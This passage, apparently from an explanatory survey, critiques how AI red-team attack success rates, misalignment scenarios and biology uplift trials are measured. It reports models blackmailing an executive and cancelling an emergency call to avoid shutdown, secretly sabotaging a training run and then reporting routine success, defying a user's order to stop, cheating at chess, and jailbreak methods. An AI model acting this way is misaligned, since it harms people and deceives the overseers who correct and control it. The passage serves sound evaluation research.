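where p(x) is how likely the prompt is as a piece of ordinary text, and p(y) is how often the response would appear if prompts came up at that natural rate. To find the best prompts for a response, the investigator only has to compare them with one another. Since p(y) is the same for all of them, it makes no difference to the comparison. The investigator can do its job equally well whether the response turns up once in ten conversations or once in a billion.

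### What the rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. If 65% of the patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40% of those on the old one do, those figures describe only the patients in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat the figures as estimates of survival in a wider population. Likewise, a red team's success rate describes only the attacks it tried. Anyone who uses it to call one model safer than another is treating it as an estimate of a more general quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, α (alpha).

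Before estimating α, researchers have to define what counts as success, the population of harmful goals from which the tested ones are sampled, the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows, and how to combine several tries at the same goal. Comparing two rates is meaningful only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some well-known jailbreaking papers made a mistake very similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

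They also point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because it usually measures the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked. Researchers also use different denominators. Dziemian and colleagues divided 8,648 successes by all attempts, for an overall rate of about 3.2%. But contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

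Franco's definition of an attempt also varies by type of attack. A tree search, in which the attacker develops several lines of attack and drops the weak ones, counts as one attempt per goal, however many prompts it sends. Each fixed disguise counts as a separate attempt, so a goal tried in six disguises counts as six. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded in 8.52% of attempts and the disguises in 0.17%. Tree search was clearly the stronger attack, but part of the fifty-fold difference comes from how attempts were counted.

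The number of attempts can matter even more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. When the organisers ran a selection of the attacks on a range of models, a single query broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. More recent models do far better. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. These two figures are comparable because both allow 15 attempts on the same test, but neither can be compared with the competition's 3.4%, which is a rate per attempt.

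Franco's comparison of models has a different problem, because the attacker changed along with the target. Fable 5.1 came out after the first round of tests, and Franco tested it with a newer attacker model because the original was no longer the strongest available. As Franco acknowledges, the rates of 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1 therefore come from different pairs of target and attacker. Fable 5.1 may be easier to break, or its attacker may have been better, and it's impossible to tell which from the rates alone.

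Fable 5 also responded to only 56.1% of the tree-search attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The overall success rate is the right one for judging the product, because an attacker cares only whether the attack works. Someone who wants to know how the models behave once they answer would instead conclude that the two are about equally safe against this attack.

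### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. Generation exploitation scored 0.89 and greedy coordinate gradient scored 0.31. The researchers who ran the comparison concluded that generation exploitation, their own method, was more effective.

Generation exploitation had produced eight answers to each harmful request under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers in all. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one, and the judge ruled on that. The rival method got a single answer per request. If each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

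1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

A method that almost never works on a given try can score 98% if it gets enough tries. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether either method is better, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving both methods 392 tries.

In a repeat of the experiment, the success rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings when the model gave one answer per request. When a request counted as successful if any of 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose with the randomness of the model's word choice.

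An average can hide this difference. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. Now suppose instead that every request has a 20% chance of success on each try. The rate with one try is still 20%, but with 49 tries nearly every request will succeed at least once. More randomness gave more requests a small chance of success, which moved the model somewhat towards the second pattern.

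Simply repeating a request can be a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and collected 50 answers to each, at a setting that made its output very random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by other researchers, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. The 83% figure is not evidence about current models, which are much harder to break, but researchers who claim that a new attack works should still show that it beats sending the unaltered request the same number of times.

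Both ways of counting are valid. The chance of at least one success matters for a persistent attacker, and the single-try success rate matters for a user who asks once and gives up. A red team that records every attempt can report both, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often didn't explain how they had calculated their rates.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a well-defined rate is misleading if the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a red team should expect to see with one answer per request:

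expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful.

In their example, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes with each system:

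| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful replies the judge catches (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Harmless replies it wrongly flags (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably less safe, though the two systems are equally easy to attack. A red team can correct for this by having people label a sample of replies from each system, estimating the judge's error rates on each, and solving the formula for α. Using the same judge isn't enough to make the comparison fair, even if its overall accuracy is the same for both systems.

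False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best models. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies but also 5% of harmless ones. The expected measured success rate is then 5.85%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless replies.

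*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks on four open models. The judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that makes thousands of attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

These judges were older, specialised models, and the people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The judges were therefore probably more accurate across all replies, but the flagged replies determine the success rate.

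Franco's panel of five much newer models was meant to prevent such errors, and it rejected many of the successes that the first scorer had flagged. But its members disagreed widely about the 6,840 replies they reviewed, with Gemini 3.8 Flash labelling 20.0% harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%. Franco argues that the gaps between targets are still accurate because the same panel judged every target. That holds only if the panel makes the same kinds of mistakes with each target, and System A and System B show why this can't be assumed. Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some behaviours on which its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

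Changing the judge that scores an attack can reverse which model looks more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of an attack on two older Anthropic models. With a simple rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### "Harmful" requests that were harmless

A red team can also make the mistake of choosing goals that wouldn't be harmful if the model complied. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests for their repetition experiment from the earlier study of 17 jailbreaking methods. Each request was supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one in the "adult content" category asked for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

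One study checked all ten requests in an earlier study's "political activities" category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without asking it to do so. The earlier study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took them as a sign of weakness, but most of the responses counted as successes may have been reasonable answers to reasonable questions.

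Comparisons between categories are doubtful even when every request is harmful. If a model complies with 10% of requests about fraud and 5% of requests about weapons, it may have a stronger tendency to help with fraud, or the fraud requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues think the comparison would be meaningful if the requests were representative of the harmful ones that real users send, because it would then show how often the product helps with each kind of harm in practice. Researchers made up the requests in most lists, so those lists can't show this.

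### What a valid rate would leave unknown

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that none of these criticisms affects red teaming as an existence proof, which shows that a behaviour can occur but not how often. The eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, would be just as informative if every judge and every published success rate were wrong.

Suppose a red team defined α, chose harmful goals that represented real ones, gave every model the same number of tries and corrected for the judge's errors. It would then know how often a certain kind of attack succeeds against each model. This is valuable to anyone worried about misuse, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely consider what the same person could have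 done with a search engine.

The team still wouldn't know how often the model misbehaves in use. Franco warns that with millions of interactions a day, success rates like these give anyone willing to keep trying a steady stream of harmful outputs. The number of harmful outputs depends on how many of the interactions are attacks. If a model has ten million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is an attack of the kind Franco tested, a success rate of 8.19% means about 82 harmful replies. Applying the same rate to all ten million conversations would give 819,000.

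An attack success rate doesn't measure what a model does when nobody asks it for anything harmful. The attacker supplies the harmful goal, and the judge checks only whether the model went along with it. A model that resisted every attack would score 0% even if it routinely faked the results of its ordinary work, while one that could be talked into almost anything might never do harm on its own initiative. Models that resist attacks may also tend to behave well unprompted, since developers train for both, but attack success rates can't be used to tell whether they do.

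*Agents of Chaos* contains one observation about unprovoked conduct. The agents could schedule their own work and pursue goals without supervision, but they rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Shapira and colleagues learned this while setting the agents up and watching them work, not by attacking them. Testers who want to study what a model does of its own accord use constructed scenarios instead of attacks.

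## Constructed scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave

A constructed scenario gives a model a role, a goal, an obstacle to the goal, and a chance to get past the obstacle by doing something wrong. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an example in which a model managed a stock portfolio. Its manager emailed to warn that the company was struggling and needed a better quarter, and another employee passed on an insider tip about a profitable trade. When the manager later asked about the trading, the model sometimes hid its use of the tip.

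The model comes up with the harmful act on its own, but the evaluator decides what the model reads and which actions it can take. Most disputes about these scenarios concern how much of the model's behavior those decisions explain.

### The blackmail study

The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and others that Anthropic published in June 2025. It tested 16 models from several companies. The law professor Peter Salib describes the set-up in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). Each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company, and in most versions it had a harmless goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. From the company's emails, it learned that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair.

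Many of the models threatened to expose Kyle. In one message, Claude told him that his wife and the board would receive the details unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers then removed parts of the scenario to find out what the behaviour depended on. To test a conflict over goals without any threat, they used a different story, in which a competitor asked the model for its employer's confidential plans.

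| Threat to replace the model | Conflict over goals | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Five leading models blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs |
| Yes | No | Models still blackmailed him |
| No | Yes | All 16 models leaked documents at least sometimes, at rates from 4% to 100% |
| No | No | No blackmail, and a single leak, by Llama 4 Maverick |

In the version with a threat but no conflict, the replacement was a better model with the same goals. Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it couldn't verify this. In the version with a conflict but no threat, the researchers made clear that the model wouldn't face negative consequences for refusing to leak.

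With instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate was still 37%, down from 96%, according to VentureBeat, which interviewed two of the researchers. In a deliberately extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Salib reports that models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average.

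The researchers tuned their prompts to get these results. In a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Lynch describes trying hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, and being shocked that the same prompts worked on every other leading model. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers acknowledge this tuning in the study's supplementary material. The scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Some versions included emails in which Kyle's colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind, to make polite persuasion look hopeless.

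The researchers didn't present the rates as forecasts. They told VentureBeat that they had seen no such behaviour in real use, and Lynch said that permission barriers largely prevent current systems from taking such actions.

### How later models have scored

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Newer models from other companies seem to resist it too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful action in 48 attempts when the blackmail and espionage scenarios were repeated on models from several companies. A length limit cut off some replies to the blackmail scenario, but all of these were heading towards a refusal.

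A perfect score could mean that the models have become better behaved, or only that they have learned how to respond to this kind of test. Anthropic's training experiments provide some evidence about which it is. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on scenarios much like the test, using examples in which the assistant resisted temptation, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

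Training on a much smaller dataset that didn't resemble the test produced the same improvement. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The resulting model also did better on a separate audit, whereas training on scenarios that resembled the test had not improved audit results.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 and later models did, so its blackmail score was a poor guide to its general behavior. The scores of later Claude models are better evidence, although their training data may have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* says that a real test now needs harder, less public scenarios.

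Researchers are still finding scenarios in which newer models misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In the story, the project leader had overruled the tested model's objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the training run would finish normally without making the intended change. It then reported a routine success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked specific questions.

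Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 of 20, but told the team each time. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model of the 12 tested to hide its interference, which it did once.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers because they refined the scenario mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate may still misbehave in a version of the scenario it wasn't tested on.

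### Whether the blackmail was a failure at all

The simplest defence of the blackmail study is that it is an existence proof. Developers train their models not to harm people, and nobody told these models to blackmail anyone, yet they did. Some did so even when their instructions ruled it out, which Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, described to VentureBeat as "a failure of model training". On this view the scenario doesn't have to be realistic, because a well-trained model shouldn't blackmail people in unrealistic situations either.

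Critics object that the scenario is too strange to show that the model did anything wrong. The affair, the shutdown and the failed objections all turn up in one mailbox, with hours or minutes left to act. It is hard to say what real situation would produce those emails, and therefore what a good assistant should do on receiving them. The model may also have treated the emails as fiction and written the next scene. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor who betrays friends on stage, which is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

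Anthropic's later research partly supports the fiction explanation. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude took the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on new stories about well-behaved AIs made it misbehave less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

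This explanation doesn't excuse the behaviour, because an agent that treats a real mailbox as part of a thriller can still send a real threat. But the cause of the blackmail affects what we can predict from the result. If dramatic cues cause it, it should be rare in offices with ordinary email, whereas if the threat of replacement causes it, it could happen whenever a company upgrades its software. Salib takes the second possibility seriously because companies replace their models all the time.

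The complaint that nobody can say what the model should have done is weak for the version in which the replacement has the same goals, since the model then has little to protect except itself. The complaint is stronger for another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 helped a company founder close down a business. In one run, the model found evidence that the founder was cheating the investors. It told the company's lawyer. It also warned the investors not to rely on the founder's figures, although he had ordered it to stop acting. Lynch and colleagues classify this as misalignment because the model acted against its user, but many people would want a human assistant to do the same.

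The blackmail study also had a political purpose. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a reasonable aim for an existence proof, but it also makes people more likely to remember the 96% as a forecast.

### The comparison with ape language

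Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, extend the criticism to research on AI "scheming" in general. They use the word to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want the system to have. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The most famous of these apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, but they had no estimate of how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance.

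The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could use language, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim had also learned that making many signs quickly tended to get him food. His longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and exaggerated interpretation. One example is the GPT-4 system card's story that the model pretended to be blind so that an online worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using the worker and operated the website for the model.

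Another example is a study of models playing chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A model that is merely bad at chess would make such moves too.

When a test makes a model choose between two conflicting instructions, one suggested control is to give it a similar conflict where little is at stake. For example, the model might have to recommend one dessert but learn that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. If it wavers just as much between finishing its work and shutting down when told, the result may reflect how it handles conflicting instructions in general, and may seem alarming only because the scenario involves shutdown.

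Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they say that not every criticism applies to every paper. Their criticism about controls is less damaging to the blackmail study than to most of the others, because that study compared versions with and without the threat and the conflict, but their criticism about contrivance applies in full. They conclude that the study shows models can behave unethically but provides little evidence of their propensity to do so or how common it would be in real use.

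### What the result is evidence for

Much of the dispute comes from running together three claims about how developers train models to behave:

1. Current training is good enough that a careful developer's models won't act flagrantly against its intentions.
2. Current training isn't good enough, for whatever reason.
3. Current training isn't good enough, and it fails for the reasons that theories of AI risk predict.

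The main theory behind the third claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation and gain power, because both help it reach the goal.

The blackmail study is strong evidence against the first claim, at least for the models of 2025. One clear case is enough to refute it, no matter how long the researchers searched for that case. Claude's perfect scores since then don't restore the claim, because models still misbehave in newer scenarios. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

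The study doesn't show whether the third claim is true. A model that valued its own survival as a means to its goals would probably blackmail Kyle. A model that was continuing a story about a cornered AI, or one that overreacted to any pressure, might do the same. Models did write about self-preservation in their reasoning, but a character in such a story would write about it too.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools, so it hadn't prepared the model for the test. With this explanation, there is less need for the third claim to explain the blackmail, but the claim isn't refuted, because instrumental convergence could still describe what models do wherever their training leaves a gap.

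If training fails because of gaps, developers can keep finding and filling them. If it fails for the reasons the theory gives, more capable models may keep finding new ways to protect themselves, and a developer who fixes one scenario at a time will fall behind.

### Circular analysis

Removing the threat and seeing whether the blackmail stops looks like a good way to decide between these explanations. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute that varied 12 features of such scenarios, explain why it can mislead. Models typically behaved perfectly in their first drafts, so they had to change the scenarios until some misbehaviour appeared. They think this is common in research on misalignment and name the blackmail study as an example. It can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers draw conclusions about the causes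 of a behaviour from a set-up that they tuned until the behaviour appeared:

1. Researchers write a scenario in which a company threatens to shut a model down. The model behaves well.
2. They reword the scenario again and again, always keeping the threat, until the model misbehaves.
3. They delete the threat and change nothing else. The model behaves better.
4. They conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour, and that the model has a propensity for self-preservation.

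The conclusion doesn't follow, because of regression to the mean. The most extreme of many results is usually extreme partly by luck, so the next measurement tends to be closer to average.

Suppose the threat has no effect and the model misbehaves 10% of the time whatever the wording. If the researchers try 100 wordings and run each one 10 times, there is about a 72% chance that at least one wording produces four or more cases of misbehaviour. Suppose they choose a wording that produced four, delete the threat and run it 10 more times. On average they will see one case, so deleting the threat will seem to have cut the rate from 40% to 10%. The rate would probably have fallen just as far if they had rerun the original wording with the threat included.

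Repeating the runs would expose that mistake, but there is a version that no amount of repetition can fix. Suppose 5% of wordings happen to confuse the model and make it misbehave 60% of the time, while the rest produce misbehaviour 2% of the time, again with or without a threat. The researchers search until they find one of the confusing wordings. Deleting the threat changes the text, and in the worst case the new text is no more likely than any other to confuse the model. Its expected rate of misbehaviour is then

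0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%

The fall from 60% to about 5% is real, and more runs would confirm it, but deleting an unrelated paragraph, such as one about the office car park, might have had the same effect. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the two explanations as a general propensity for self-preservation and a general weakness that lets a carefully built prompt push a model into almost anything.

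The blackmail study is partly protected against this problem. The researchers tuned the prompts on Claude, but the prompts also worked on other companies' models, so they can't have depended entirely on one model's quirks. Models also kept blackmailing Kyle after the researchers removed the conflict over goals, and a fragile prompt probably would have stopped working after that change.

The near-perfect result in the version with neither a threat nor a conflict is less informative than it seems. A model with nothing to gain from blackmail should leave Kyle alone whether it cares about survival, is acting out a story or gives in to pressure. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test versions for which they predict different behavior, such as one with a threat to something other than the model.

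Järviniemi and colleagues accept tuning a scenario when the aim is only to demonstrate a failure. Their own experiment was about causes, so they tested each change to a scenario on random combinations of circumstances and on randomly chosen models. They kept a change only if it raised misbehaviour in general, not just in the version where they expected it.

### PropensityBench

PropensityBench, by Sehwag and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by fixing the levels of pressure in advance and applying them to thousands of scenarios. It combines 979 basic scenarios with six kinds of pressure, such as shortages of time or money and threats to the model, to make 5,874 tasks. The tasks concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself and acquiring resources.

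Each task gives the model a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. But the safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error is not its fault. It can then keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

The test then sends up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, from increasingly senior people. The model has up to 12 turns to respond to each. If it gives up, the next message arrives anyway. The run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out, and a model's score is the share of tasks in which it used the harmful tool at all. These are some of the results:

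| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The last column shows the results when the harmful tool had a milder name. For example, a name that referred to forcing an "escalation" of privileges became one that referred to enabling "direct log access". The models that had resisted pressure best were among the most affected, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash used the tool about as often under either name. Sehwag and colleagues infer that some models avoid harm by reacting to alarming words more than by considering consequences. Yet when asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool.

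Whether the score can be called a propensity depends on which results one looks at. The benchmark has much of what Voudouris and colleagues ask for. The testers defined the levels of pressure before they saw the behaviour, and unlike a jailbreaker, they didn't adapt their messages to the model's replies. A curve showing how often each model misbehaves at each level of pressure is a rough response function for these scenarios.

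The headline score is harder to defend, because a model under full pressure has many more chances to fail. The score without pressure covers only the first stage of a run, while the score under full pressure covers that stage and 12 more. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of using the harmful tool at each stage and the pressure makes no difference. Its score would still rise from 5% to

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

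Pressure probably has an effect. In some models, more than 90% of the harmful choices came immediately after a pressure message. But each message also restarts a model that has given up, so the timing doesn't fully separate the effect of pressure from the effect of another chance to act. Sending 12 neutral reminders to some of the models would have separated the two.

The broken safe tool also makes the test less realistic, because real tools seldom fail every time while a series of managers demands results and the only working alternative is forbidden. The 46.9% score therefore measures how often models give in when the safe tool never works and the demands don't stop. The comparison between tool names is more convincing, since models have the same number of chances to misbehave in both versions and the same safe tool fails in both. It is good evidence that wording affects these models'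 choices, however often they would misbehave in ordinary work.

### When the model suspects a test

All these scenarios are fictional, and a model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In one version of the blackmail study, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. According to VentureBeat, Claude blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was a test.

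Salib takes this as a sign that models may behave worse in real use than in tests. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign whether Claude believed the scenario was real. The runs in which it did may have differed in other ways, and a model already inclined towards blackmail may be more likely to write that the scenario is real.

Summerfield and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the term. In one experiment, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being tested. But the ability to sort transcripts doesn't show that a model knows whether it is being tested itself, just as a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

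In the sabotage scenario, Lynch and colleagues counted how often models wrote that they might be in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5 of 20, and each of the other companies' models in at most 2 of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro also sabotaged the work in secret more often than any other model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if suspicion of a test always improved behaviour. Its rate of secret sabotage differed little between the runs in which it mentioned a test (7 of 12) and those in which it didn't (4 of 8).

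A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model would misbehave in 30% of real situations like the one in the scenario, and it suspects a test in 80% of runs. If suspicion makes it cautious, so that it misbehaves in only 5% of those runs, the measured rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If it treats the test as a game in which it plays the villain, and misbehaves in 50% of those runs, the measured rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%. An evaluator who sees only the final rate can't tell whether it is too low or too high.

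Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test can still leave runs in which it suspects one without saying so. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs without any such remark, but they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

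## Uplift studies

An uplift study tests what people can do with a model's help, whereas red teaming and constructed scenarios test what the model itself does. Governments and developers mostly use these studies to learn whether a model would help someone commit a serious crime, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network.

### How a trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that uses the model or a control group, which can usually use the internet with its AI features blocked. Assessors score everyone's results by rules fixed in advance, ideally without knowing who had the model. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't, and random assignment spreads such differences across both groups.

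Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

U is HAI divided by H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance without it. If U is 1, the AI makes no difference. If nobody can do the task unaided, H is zero and U is infinite, which the researchers would treat as a warning that the AI has made a new kind of harm possible.

Uplift can also mean the difference, HAI − H, which can rank models differently from the ratio. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% triples it, but only two more people in 100 succeed. Raising the rate from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of only 1.5, but twenty more people in 100 succeed. The difference is more useful for estimating how many people could carry out an attack.

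Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the AI on its own. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the people and the model achieved something together or the people only copied the model's answer.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with hands-on biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a safe virus that can't reproduce by itself.

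Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had an equipped laboratory, a list of goals and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous answers.

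The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so and five without. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
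| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these gaps is statistically significant. The gap in growing cells came closest, and the group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%). This is weaker evidence because people may have dropped out for reasons related to the tools they had, so excluding them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

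For the three core tasks together, U was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped novices a little.

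The intervals are wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing that figure in advance, such as a fivefold uplift, and claiming safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size. Hong and colleagues' interval rules out a fivefold uplift, at least for these novices and models, but not a doubling. Someone who would worry about a doubling has therefore learned very little from the lack of a significant difference.

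The result still surprised most experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report predictions that 77 people made before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and overestimated what novices could do even without AI.

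Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein, using either an AI model or the internet alone. Researchers can use a study that small to learn how to run a trial, but it can hardly detect uplift. Suppose four out of five people succeed with a model and one out of five without it. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in five.

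### Biology problems on a computer

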